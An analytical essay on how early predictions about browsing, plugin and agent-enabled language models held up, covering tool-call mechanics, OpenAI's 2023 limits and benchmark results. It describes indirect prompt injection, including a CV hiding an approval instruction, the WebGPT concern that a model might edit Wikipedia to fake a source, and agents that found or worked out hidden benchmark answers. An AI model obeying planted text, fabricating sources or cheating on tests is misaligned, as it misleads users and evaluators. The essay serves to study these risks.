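# How early predictions about browsing and plugin-enabled models held up

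## What did browsing and plugins add to a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, let people use such a model through a chat window, but at first the model had no access to anything outside the chat. Over the next two years, OpenAI and its competitors gave their models web browsers, programming environments and access to other companies' online services. Researchers, companies and commentators predicted that these connections would transform what the models could do and how people could misuse them. Most of those predictions are now old enough to check, but checking them fairly requires some understanding of what the connections were, because people used "browsing" and "plugins" loosely for several different things.

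### A model on its own

Developers train a language model on text collected up to a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, and the model has no information about anything later. For ChatGPT in early 2023, the cutoff was September 2021. *GPT-4 Release*, a March 2023 briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the same date for most of GPT-4's training text. A user who asked that month about the latest Oscars was asking about a ceremony held about eighteen months after the cutoff. In November 2023, OpenAI moved the cutoff to April 2023, according to Gizmodo's *New Knowledge Cutoff*.

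Training on newer text moves a model's cutoff forward but doesn't fix a more basic limitation. OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), states that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text." A model can write perfect instructions for booking a flight, but the flight isn't booked until a person or another program carries them out. A model can act only through software that treats some of its text as commands.

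Browsing tools and plugins give a language model "affordances", which are things an AI system can do or reach because of how people have connected it, such as reading web pages, sending email or spending money. Because affordances depend on these connections, two copies of the same model can have entirely different ones. An affordance limit deliberately restricts an affordance, for example by letting a model read web pages but not submit forms.

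### One tool call, step by step

In 2023, a ChatGPT plugin was a service from an outside company or programmer that the model could use during a conversation. The first ones came from Expedia, Kayak, Instacart, Wolfram, Zapier and a few others. (OpenAI's 2026 documentation, *Plugins*, uses the word for a different kind of package.) A day after OpenAI announced plugins, the programmer Simon Willison published nearly everything sent back and forth in one exchange in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (2023). Willison maintains Datasette, a free tool for putting databases on the web, and wanted ChatGPT to answer questions from the database behind Datasette's own site.

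1. Willison put two short files on the site. One was the manifest. It held the plugin's name, a contact address, a note that no login was necessary, and two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. The description for people was a single line. The description for the model was a paragraph of instructions in English, with advice on how to phrase database queries and which command to avoid. The other file set out the interface in a standard format, OpenAPI: the address that accepts requests, the name and type of each item a request must contain, and the form of the response.
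2. A user switched the plugin on. ChatGPT's software then copied the descriptions into the model's context, meaning all the text that the model takes into account when it produces its next word. Users did not see this happen. *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the documentation on this point: the description went into a message "invisible to end users".
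3. The user asked, "What are the most popular plugins?", meaning add-ons for Datasette. With the question and the description both in its context, the model produced a request instead of an answer. The request was a query, in the database language SQL, for the five add-ons with the most stars (a star is roughly a programmer's "like").
4. OpenAI's software sent the request to the Datasette server, which ran it as it would run anyone's query and returned five names with their star counts, from 84 down to 44.
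5. The software added those lines to the context, and the model carried on from there with a readable reply.

That is a tool call, in which the model writes a structured request, surrounding software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as text. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) traced the same cycle through Kayak's travel plugin and described details that are missing from Willison's small example. When several plugins were switched on, the model picked one by comparing the user's question with descriptions written by the plugins' developers. It also decided what data to send, which could include details the user had never typed, such as country and state. Apart from logging in, users hardly ever dealt with plugins directly, so much depended on how the model interpreted a few sentences written by a developer the user didn't know.

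OpenAI's 2021 research prototype, WebGPT, could search the web only after being trained on about 6,000 recordings of people using a text browser. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) explain in *WebGPT* that a model with only ordinary training did not know the format of the commands. By 2023, a one-paragraph description was enough for a model to use a new tool, and anyone with a web service could add a tool to ChatGPT in about a day. The tools did not work reliably. Willison caught the model making up answers even though it had just looked them up, and suspected that ChatGPT was cutting long results short and the model was filling in the missing parts.

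In June 2023 OpenAI offered the same mechanism to all developers using its models, under the name "function calling". It had trained the models to recognise when a function call was needed and to write it in the right form. For instance, a model could turn an instruction to email Anya about coffee into a call to an email function, with the recipient and body filled in. The developer's program would then send the email.

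The last step of the cycle, where the result returns as text, is probably the most consequential part of the design. Programmers can make a conventional database program keep the command it is executing separate from the data it is searching. A language model receives the user's question, the plugin's description and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next from all of it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter regards the CV as data, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will treat the hidden line as data rather than as an instruction.

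Every feature that brings outside text into a model creates an opening for indirect prompt injection, an attack in which that text redirects the model. OpenAI knew about this risk early. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) mentions a working demonstration that used text from an untrusted tool, and advises developers to rely on trusted tools and to ask the user before any action with real-world effects.

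### Four affordances that people lumped together

Reading the web is the most modest of the four and requires little, as WebGPT shows. At each step, the software gave the model a written summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and some notes. The model answered with one command from a short list. It could search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, save a quotation or stop. The browser that OpenAI built for ChatGPT in 2023 grew out of this work, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare* reported at the time. Reading the web mostly brings information in, but it always sends some out, because a browser has to send an address to fetch a page. That address can carry other information, and Willison's plugin used it to send whole database queries.

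OpenAI's code interpreter let the model write Python programs, run them and see the output. Early users had it solve mathematical problems, analyse data and convert files between formats. A model that would otherwise guess at a long calculation can run a program to work it out. None of this needs a connection to the outside world, and the effects stay inside the machine that runs the program.

Some plugins let a language model take actions as well as retrieve information, though OpenAI described plugins as "eyes and ears" for language models. Its announcement mentioned booking flights and ordering food, and Zapier's plugin linked ChatGPT to Gmail, among other applications. Mistakes in such actions can cost money or affect other people, and some can't be undone. Nakano and colleagues had worried about this ability in 2021 and deliberately left it out of WebGPT. If WebGPT could fill in forms,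 they reasoned, it could edit Wikipedia to create a respectable-looking source for its own answer. Even without a human demonstration, the model might stumble on such an edit during training, and if the edit improved its score, training would probably reinforce the behaviour. They thought the risk from WebGPT was very low, but argued that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise as the models became more capable.

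The last capability is looping without a human. The standard example is AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, a week after plugins. The user typed in a goal, and GPT-4 turned it into a list of tasks and worked through them. *DANA* (2024) describes AutoGPT as breaking any task it could not finish at once into smaller ones. It could issue commands to search Google, read and write files, or write and run Python code. Each result went back to the model, which chose the next command. Because a model's context has a fixed size, AutoGPT also saved notes to a separate memory and fetched them when they seemed relevant.

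A scaffold is software that runs a model's tool calls, stores its notes and prompts it again until a task ends. An agent is a model that uses a scaffold to take many steps towards a goal with little human input between them. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) reduces the core of an agent to a model that runs tools in a loop until a stopping condition is met.

WebGPT ran in a loop before AutoGPT did in 2023, taking up to 100 actions per question, but its loop could only end in an answer. AutoGPT accepted any goal and had more powerful commands. By default, it stopped after every action and waited for the user to approve the next one. Users could remove this wait by adding one word on the command line to switch on "Continuous Mode". The instructions in *Auto-GPT*, an early copy of the project's page, call that mode "potentially dangerous" and warn that the program might run forever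 or do things the user would not normally authorise.

In practice AutoGPT was more a demonstration than a practical tool. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) lists its main weakness as getting stuck, repeating itself without detecting that it had gone off task. Weng (2023) classed it as a proof of concept in an overview of agents that June. It still matters for judging the predictions because it ran on the user's own computer and reached GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid interface for programmers. Any restrictions OpenAI put on the browser and code interpreter inside ChatGPT did not apply to a hobbyist using the same model this way at home.

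### The limits at launch

Those restrictions were fairly extensive. In March 2023 OpenAI set the following:

- The browser could make only GET requests, the kind that fetch a page. It could not submit forms, which ruled out most ways of posting, buying or signing up.
- Searches went through Microsoft's Bing with its safe mode on. The browser obeyed the files in which website owners ask automated visitors to stay away, and rate limits kept it from flooding any site with traffic.
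- The code interpreter ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access and a cap on resources. The session lasted no longer than the conversation.
- Plugins from other companies could change things, but their developers had to build in a step where the user confirmed any request of the kind that submits data.
- A plugin was available to the model only if the user had chosen it for that conversation.
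- Access began with a waitlist, and OpenAI let in a small number of developers and paying subscribers first.

OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent email and get around the model's safety restrictions.

Some of these limits were firmer than others. The sandbox had no internet access and the browser could not submit forms, so no prompt could get the model past either limit. The confirmation step, however, depended on hundreds of outside developers doing as OpenAI asked. Iqbal and colleagues, who examined the plugin store that summer, judged OpenAI's rules insufficient and cited developers' experiences and online anecdotes suggesting that OpenAI did not fully enforce them. OpenAI also did not present the limits as permanent. It called the sandbox's lack of internet access "the right initial tradeoff", and it retired plugins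 in 2024 while models' access to tools kept growing.

| Date | System | What the model could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT, a research prototype | Search and read the live web through text commands |
| February 2023 | Microsoft's Bing Chat | Answer the public's questions with the help of live search |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins; AutoGPT | Run code, call outside services, pursue a goal in a loop |
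| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use for its model Claude | Operate a computer from screenshots, with mouse and keyboard |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Fill in forms and place orders in a web browser |
| 2026 | Personal agents from several companies | Act through a user's own email, shopping and other accounts |

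## What was predicted between 2022 and 2024, and by whom?

Most of the predictions come from a few weeks in spring 2023, starting with OpenAI's plugin announcement on 23 March. A few are older, and one of the most ambitious came in June 2024. They were mostly warnings and sales pitches, with hardly any strict forecasts, and several relied on the same evidence. They can be grouped by subject into six claims.

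### Tools would make models much more capable

In September 2022, Adept, a start-up that trained models to operate software, expected its models to end up doing "arbitrary things on a computer" and to speed up breakthroughs in every field. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) introduced a model that clicked, typed and scrolled in a web browser. Given one sentence, it could complete a job that might take ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customer records. The model was still slow, and Adept sped up the demonstration videos.

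Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a narrower claim in March 2023: tools would repair particular weaknesses. Stratechery's *ChatGPT Gets a Computer* shows three questions that GPT-4 got wrong alone and right with Wolfram's plugin. Thompson also thought that plugins had disposed of a stock example of hallucination, in which a chatbot makes up Tesla's revenue, because ChatGPT could now look the figure up. (The figure it found was out of date.)

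In September 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders predicted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Tool Use* that good tool use would "supercharge" AI more than any advance so far. They imagined a model that, when asked a question about Roman law that it couldn't answer, would search academic databases and retrain itself before replying. They also admitted that nobody yet knew how well this would work.

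The most developed version came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in June 2024. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, attributes progress in AI to more computing power for training, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. A person does much better on a hard maths problem with a scratchpad than by answering with the first thing that comes to mind. Aschenbrenner argued that a model without a computer is similarly handicapped, as a person would be. His evidence included results on agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates models. GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks in its raw form, 20% with the further training it had at release, and nearly 40% after better training, tools and scaffolds.

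Aschenbrenner thought three more steps would turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues by 2027. Models would need to absorb the background that a new employee picks up in the first month, work on one problem for the equivalent of weeks instead of minutes, and use a computer as a person does, joining calls and sending messages. Aschenbrenner considered computer use the most straightforward of the three. The essay acknowledges large error bars and the possibility that unhobbling would stall at "expert chatbots". Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the argument rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

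"Unhobbling" is too broad a category for judging tools specifically. Aschenbrenner's list includes training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning and longer contexts as well as tools and scaffolds, and the METR figures mix several of these. A very capable agent in 2027 would support the overall prediction without showing how much of the improvement came from tools. Researchers have tried to separate these contributions by estimating each technique's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the technique's benefit.

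### People would use the tools widely, with large economic effects

OpenAI cited its own working paper to predict that models with tools "will likely have much greater economic impacts than those without". This is one of the few predictions with an explicit comparison. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, made the same point in *AI Safety Newsletter #1* in April 2023. But it took its estimate of the share of jobs that tools would expose to AI from OpenAI's paper, so the two predictions shouldn't count as independent.

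Others predicted how the tools would spread. Thompson thought it "certain" that many more plugins would follow. Wired's *CHATGPT UNLEASHED* (2023) reports that Jim Fan, an AI scientist at Nvidia, expected the next ChatGPT to be a "meta-app" that uses other apps, and thought this might help OpenAI compete with Apple's and Google's app stores. OpenAI expected open standards to emerge for connecting applications to AI. That prediction got little attention but is unusually easy to check.

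Adept made the most far-reaching prediction, that "a few years from now" people would do most of their computing by telling the machine what they wanted, and that menus and buttons would look as dated as landline phones. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expected companies to be slow to adapt their work to half-finished agents. He thought a finished agent could take over a remote worker's job without such changes, so much of the economic value might arrive in one jump.

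### Text on the web would take control of models

In March 2023, this claim had the strongest evidence behind it because the attack already worked. OpenAI's testers had used plugins for prompt injection before the launch. Security researchers had also posted demonstrations in which planted text gave an attacker remote control of a chat model, leaked the user's data, or spread to other models. It was still unclear whether such attacks would keep working once companies tried to stop them, and whether anyone would use them on real people.

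### Criminals would gain

OpenAI warned that plugins could increase the capabilities of "bad actors who would defraud, mislead, or abuse others". Schneier and Sanders gave an example in which a model finds someone's phone number, calls them to secretly record their voice, and guesses which bank they use from the largest ones nearby. It then imitates the victim on a call to the bank, resets the password and gives the money to a political party. Because each step uses an ordinary tool, they thought the danger depended on the combination of tools. In their view, looking things up carries little risk and sending messages to strangers carries much more, but having both abilities makes each more dangerous.

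The Center for AI Safety worried instead that people could attach the same plugins to a model that, unlike OpenAI's GPT-4, had not been trained to refuse some harmful requests. Its newsletter gave the example of GPT-4chan, which its creator had trained on posts from the notoriously abusive forum 4chan. If this is right, OpenAI's safeguards on its own model are a poor guide to what criminals could do.

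### Chemical and biological weapons would come closer

OpenAI hired about 50 outside academics and experts to test GPT-4 before its release. One of them, Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, used plugins to look for a possible chemical weapon and a place to have it made. He told the Financial Times that the technology would let everyone do chemistry faster and more accurately, but that there was a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry". *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023) reports that OpenAI used the findings to block such results before the public release, so White was describing a version of the model that the public never had.

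The Center for AI Safety's newsletter added that GPT-4 could provide information about making biological weapons, that people knew how to get around its refusals, and that plugins might now let it act on that information. Neither White nor the newsletter estimated the uplift, meaning how much better a person would do with the model than with a search engine and the same scientific papers.

### Models would take harmful actions that nobody asked for

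The WebGPT researchers had made the most careful version of this argument in December 2021. They thought their system was safe because it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. They wrote that a sufficiently capable system might find a way past such limits, but that WebGPT was far too weak to do so. Because the same browser could be unsafe for a later model, Nakano and colleagues wanted the burden of proof to rise with capability, during training as well as after release. They suggested tripwire tests, which are meant to detect early on when a model exploits its situation. This is more a rule for developers than a forecast, but it can still be used to check whether companies asked for more evidence as they gave better models more access.

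By spring 2023 the warnings were more urgent. Some safety researchers had hoped to keep advanced AI systems in a "box" that let out only text, and the Center for AI Safety objected that plugins did the opposite. The Center wrote in its newsletter that models could now take risky actions "without human oversight", which was an exaggeration, since OpenAI's rules required a confirmation step for many of those actions. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, who had been one of OpenAI's testers, warned Murgia of a world with humans "out of the loop", and asked what would happen if a chatbot could publish private information, get into a bank account or send police to someone's home. José Hernández-Orallo, another tester, thought that a model with internet access "could be a very powerful system connected to the world". One writer on an internet forum went further, conceding that GPT-4 might not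 be able to destroy civilisation but arguing that a few more generations of models and the right mix of plugins could produce an agent that could, and that by then the economy would depend on it too much to turn back.

On Twitter, the AI safety researcher known as davidad (2023) pointed out that OpenAI had cut its code interpreter off from the internet for safety while connecting ChatGPT to 5,000 apps through Zapier. Someone replied that the model had no goals, and that although giving it real-world controls could be dangerous in the way a self-driving car is, this type of model would never take over the world. In davidad's view, a model without goals could still simulate something that had them. They disagreed about catastrophe, but both positions allow for ordinary accidents, in which a model with no goals of its own makes a harmful mistake.

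### The argument that plugins changed very little

Many of these warnings assumed that plugins gave GPT-4 new powers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz questioned this within days of the announcement, though he was scathing about OpenAI's approach to safety. He argued that developers could already put GPT-4 inside any Python program and run it in a loop, using its API, the interface that lets other programs use the model. Users could do what OpenAI was doing themselves with slightly more effort, so if GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to everything, it had been dangerous since the API became available.

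AutoGPT, which appeared a week after plugins and didn't use them, is good evidence for this. A contributor to the online discussion *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Large Language Models, and Image Synthesis* also observed that March that "no plug-ins are really required", but found it alarming. In the contributor's view, GPT-4 was only a few lines of code away from trading on financial markets and spending the profits online. The argument shows that plugins weren't the source of the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk was small.

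Mowshowitz listed four ways in which plugins might still add some:

- They made tools easy for people who can't program, who might also trust them more because they came as standard.
- They made it easier and more rewarding for developers to build connections, so there would be more of them.
- They could get everyone into bad habits.
- OpenAI could train the model to use plugins well, which works better than explaining each tool in the prompt.

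Mowshowitz added the last of these only after reading an account by Wolfram's company of how OpenAI had taught the model when to call its plugin. In the comments, a reader had attacked the original post for leaving it out, arguing that a model that misunderstands a developer's description of a tool will keep making the same mistake because it can't learn from that mistake. When another commenter asked for evidence, the reader admitted to inferring the training from the fact that plugins worked at all. Mowshowitz accepted that trained tool use was substantially better than improvised versions. In the revised post, he still doubted that plugins were a large fundamental change, but called their practical impact "huge".

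I think the API argument mostly holds for what a skilled person could do.

Training was the only advantage outside developers couldn't copy, and it lasted less than three months, until OpenAI offered them all function calling in June 2023. The other three reasons concern how many people would connect models to other systems and how carelessly they would do it, so the argument is much weaker against predictions about ordinary users than against predictions about expert attackers.

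### Forecasts with numbers

Few people attached probabilities to these predictions. The expert survey in the Center for AI Safety newsletter is typical. In 2022, 48% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, but the question was about AI in general, not tools.

Forecasting websites came closer. On Metaculus, where users submit probabilities, 43 people estimated when someone would first report that an agent like AutoGPT had been used to do significant harm. Their median answer in Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported...* (2023) was 5 May 2024, about a year away. The middle half of the forecast ran from November 2023 to January 2025, with only a 4.3% chance of a date after 30 December 2026. Forecasters were much less worried about self-improvement. In NMorrison's *Before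 July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* (2023), 226 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and the answer was no. That question covered only two months, so the result is little evidence for or against the longer-term ideas of Schneier and Sanders.

Another Metaculus user, Spirit59, proposed a test of economic ability in *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, "Go make $1 million..."*. The AI system would start with $100,000 and have a few months to make the money through an online shopping site. The 57 forecasters gave a 13% chance of success before 2030.

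Two questions on Manifold, where people bet with play money, show how much the wording matters. *Will AutoGPT-style AI Agents mostly work before the end of 2024?* stood at 20% at one point. Its author planned to settle it by trying some agents and considering how many people used them. The author was later impressed by the new models but saw little adoption outside programming, and leaned towards settling the question at 50% or 75%. *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* instead set a test whose result anyone could check. It would settle as "yes" only if its author or another Manifold user, blindfolded and using only voice commands, could get an AI agent to log in to Manifold and settle a question there as "yes" within 30 minutes.

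### What would count as right or wrong

Most of the other predictions resemble the vague Manifold question. Few give a timeframe. Adept predicted "a few years", and Aschenbrenner predicted 2027, which has not yet arrived. Many use "could" or "may", so no outcome can contradict them. Willison wrote on launch day that plugins might "obsolete—or launch—a thousand startups", which fits most outcomes. OpenAI's testers described what plugins could do "if released without safeguards", so a lack of harm might mean that they were wrong or that the safeguards worked.

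The biggest problem is the lack of a stated comparison. "More dangerous" might mean more dangerous than the same model without tools, than the same model through the API, or than a person with a search engine. Models also improved a great deal after 2023, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, gains from better training would look like gains from tools. The criteria below specify a comparison for each claim.

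| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools greatly raise capability | The same model does far better with tools than without them, including on realistic work | Tools add little when researchers keep the model the same |
| Tools greatly raise use and economic effect | Many people use tools regularly, and revenue, output or employment changes as a result | People mostly ignore the tools, or use them without measurable economic results |
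| Web content hijacks models | Hidden text keeps redirecting widely used products, and attackers exploit this against real users | Defences bring the attack success rate (the share of attempts that work) close to zero, even against attackers who adapt |
| Criminals gain | Investigators document crimes that tools made possible, cheaper or much larger | Criminals get nothing from tools that they couldn't get from a plain chatbot or existing software |
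| Chemical and biological weapons come closer | In controlled trials, people with a tool-using model get further than people with ordinary internet access | Trials with enough participants find no meaningful difference |
| Models take harmful actions nobody asked for | A model on an ordinary task causes real harm that neither its user nor an attacker wanted | Such actions appear only in artificial tests, or stay rare and trivial as use grows |

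A single incident could fit several of these rows. Hendrycks gave the example of a chatbot getting into someone's bank account, but didn't specify who was responsible. If a thief told the chatbot to do it, the incident is evidence that criminals benefit. If the chatbot followed an instruction planted in a web page, it is evidence of hijacking, and possibly of criminal benefit too. It supports the claim about unrequested actions only if the chatbot was trying to carry out a harmless request.

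## Did tools make models much more capable?

The fairest way to check this prediction is to give one model the same task with and without tools. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the strongest numerical case of the period in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, where they converted results from other researchers' papers into a single unit.

### Measuring a tool in training compute

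A calculator might raise a model's arithmetic score by ten points, and a search engine might raise its general knowledge score by five. It isn't obvious which is the bigger improvement. Davidson and colleagues made such improvements comparable by working out each technique's compute-equivalent gain, in four steps:

1. Measure the performance, p, of a model that took an amount of compute C to train.
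2. Give the model the tool and measure its new performance, p\*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute a developer would need to train a model that reaches p\* without the tool.
4. Divide one by the other. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

A gain of 5 means that the tool helped as much, on that test, as training with five times the compute.

The training compute a model would need to match a tool-using model without the tool is usually unknown, so Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for a small model with a tool that beat a larger model without one. The ratio of the two models' training compute then gives a minimum for the gain. Their main example for tools was Toolformer, a research model that could use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Training it took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, while GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly twenty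 times as many. Toolformer still beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so the gain on those tests was over 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools added about 0.1% to its training compute. For WebGPT, OpenAI's browsing prototype, they estimated a gain of over 13 for about 0.01% more training compute.

More training tends to improve a model at almost everything, whereas a calculator helps only with arithmetic, so despite these numbers, a model with tools isn't necessarily as useful as one trained with twenty times the compute. Toolformer's gain ranged from over 20 down to about 1, which means no improvement. The low end was in translation, even though Toolformer had a translation tool.

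The WebGPT number is also less relevant than it looks. It comes from comparing versions of WebGPT that had learned from more or fewer recordings of people browsing. Using eight times as many recordings improved the answers more than increasing the model's size from 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 175 billion. Every version had the browser, so the number measures how much practice with a browser helped, not how much access to one did.

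Davidson and colleagues acknowledged several other weaknesses. They ran no experiments, and the researchers whose data they used had an incentive to pick tests that made their techniques look good. Toolformer and GPT-3 differ in design and training data as well as in tools. A gain measured on a small model may be larger or smaller on a big one. On a test where extra training barely helps, C′ becomes enormous, so any useful tool gets an enormous score. The measure often fails completely for agents, because no amount of training lets a model open a web page without a connection to the web.

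The researchers had more confidence in the overall pattern than in any single estimate. Most of the techniques they surveyed, including many that didn't involve tools, improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They suggested that developers leave a safety buffer for improvements others might add later. The paper is much stronger evidence for Ben Thompson's modest claim that tools repair particular weaknesses than for Schneier and Sanders's claim that tools would "supercharge" AI.

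### GPT-4 with plugins on everyday questions

In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) tested the bigger claim more directly. They wrote 466 questions that people find simple but tedious. One was how many patients had enrolled in a clinical trial on acne, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. Its writer needed eight steps and eight minutes to answer it. Another required adding up a fast-food chain's sales, excluding drinks, from an attached spreadsheet. Each question has one short correct answer, so scoring is automatic. Level 1 questions, the easiest, need at most one tool and about five steps. Level 2 questions usually need several tools and between five and ten steps, and Level 3 questions can need any number of either.

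This is the percentage that each system, and each group of people, got right:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| First page of a web search | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

Across all questions, people got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%. GPT-4 alone got about 4%, mostly by remembering facts that people would have had to look up. Plugins more than tripled the score, but GPT-4 still failed about six questions in seven. The result could have been cited as evidence that tools mattered or that they were overhyped.

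The 15% is also a favorable estimate for the plugins. In late 2023, a ChatGPT user had to choose between the code interpreter and up to three plugins. For each question, the researchers switched on the tools they guessed would help most. They call the score an "oracle" estimate because it shows what GPT-4 might have done if something had reliably chosen the right tools for it. They also couldn't repeat the test exactly, since plugins kept changing or disappearing from the store.

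AutoGPT, which had to choose its own tools, averaged just under 5%, about the same as GPT-4 with no tools. It did somewhat better than GPT-4 alone at Level 1 and worse at Level 2, where it got roughly one question in 250. It took nearly 8 minutes for a Level 1 question and nearly 12 for a Level 2 question, slightly longer than people took, while GPT-4 with plugins took well under a minute. Unfair treatment is an unlikely explanation for the low scores, because one of the paper's authors worked at AutoGPT. Mialon and colleagues suspected the prompts and settings that AutoGPT used with GPT-4, and wanted a new test.

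AutoGPT could browse the web and run code, which covers most of what GAIA requires, so a lack of tools doesn't explain its score. When a human chose the tools, GPT-4 succeeded about three times as often as AutoGPT.

### How scores rose after 2023

By June 2026, AI systems had caught up with people on GAIA. The top entry on the public *GAIA Leaderboard*, from CustomGPT.ai, scored 93.36% on the questions whose answers the organisers keep private. It scored 87.76% at Level 3, where every system had scored zero in 2023.

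I'd treat that entry as a sign of what is possible, not a typical result. The leaderboard shows only the best run for each entry, and this one is labelled version 22, so repeated attempts may have raised the score. It also combines four models. Kapoor, Stroebl and others set up a stricter comparison, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), at Princeton University. Their 2025 paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describes 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, with standard software and a record of every step.

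The highest score on HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* page is 64.85%, from Claude Opus 4. HAL has not tested any 2026 models on GAIA, which explains part of the difference. But the CustomGPT.ai entry also used 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose best HAL scores are 62.8% and 28.5%. HAL used a different set of 165 GAIA questions with public answers, which should, if anything, have made high scores easier. The published scores don't show whether CustomGPT.ai built a much better scaffold or whether much of the difference comes from tuning and picking the best run.

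The scaffold that connects a model to its tools can make a large difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64% in one of HAL's scaffolds and 36% in another, with the same reasoning setting and questions. The two runs cost about the same, at $122 and $114. This makes it hard to give a single number for what tools add, because the gap between two scaffolds for the same model can be larger than the gap between two generations of models.

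BrowseComp is a harder test of web search. OpenAI published it in April 2025, with questions whose answers are difficult to find but easy to check. GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's standard model, got 0.6% right from memory and 1.9% with a browser. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that the company had trained for long web searches, got about half. Scores in 2026 are far higher:

- GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%, according to a comparison in R&D World.
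- Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.
- GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Newer models have come out since, such as the one in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but this benchmark leaves little room for improvement. Anthropic also had ten copies of Opus 5 search as a team. The team scored 93.6%, about three points higher than one copy alone, and was nearly six times as fast.

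Web access makes cheating easier, because an agent can search for the answers to the test. In HAL's runs on a similar benchmark, AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases of an agent finding the official answers, either in a research paper or on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. One model worked out BrowseComp's hidden answers. GAIA's organisers have closed their leaderboard for the questions with public answers because it was "no longer informative". Anthropic checks its BrowseComp runs for leaks and counts the affected answers as wrong. Eight cases are far too few to explain a rise from 2% to 90%, but cheating could easily account for a difference of a point or two between recent models.

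OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard, as Adept had hoped its model would. At its release in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. On a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% and Claude Mythos Preview 85.4% in a comparison by R&D World. A harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, came out in 2026 with longer tasks, each allowing up to 500 actions. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, scored 55.7% on OSWorld 2.0, and Claude Opus 5 reached 70.6% about two months later.

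OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a subset of OSWorld 2.0 tasks that need no internet connection, with credit for partly finished work. Opus 5 scored 70.2% with the same tasks and scoring. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations. Aschenbrenner had called computer use the most straightforward of the three steps towards an AI colleague, and these results roughly fit his argument.

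### Why the same tool can look useless and then transformative

Part of the explanation is that errors compound over many steps. Suppose a task takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is pⁿ. For a ten-step task, that is about 11% when the model is 80% reliable at each step and about 82% when it is 98% reliable. With the same tool, an 18-percentage-point improvement in the model's reliability per step would take the product from usually failing to usually working.

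| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

The GAIA results fit this pattern. If a typical Level 2 question takes seven steps, GPT-4's 9.7% with plugins corresponds to about 72% reliability per step, and the 2026 record of 91.82% corresponds to about 99%. This is only a rough illustration, since GPT-4 failed some questions because it couldn't process an image or a file at all, rather than because it was unreliable.

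The table also shows why a model can be excellent at short tasks and still fail at long ones. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time fails most 50-step tasks. This is probably one reason Opus 4.8 did so much worse on OSWorld 2.0 than on the older version.

The weakest assumption is that one mistake makes the whole task fail. Agents often notice their mistakes and try again. If a model gets a step right 80% of the time and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90, or 98%. So a model can move from the top row of the table to the third by getting better at catching its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

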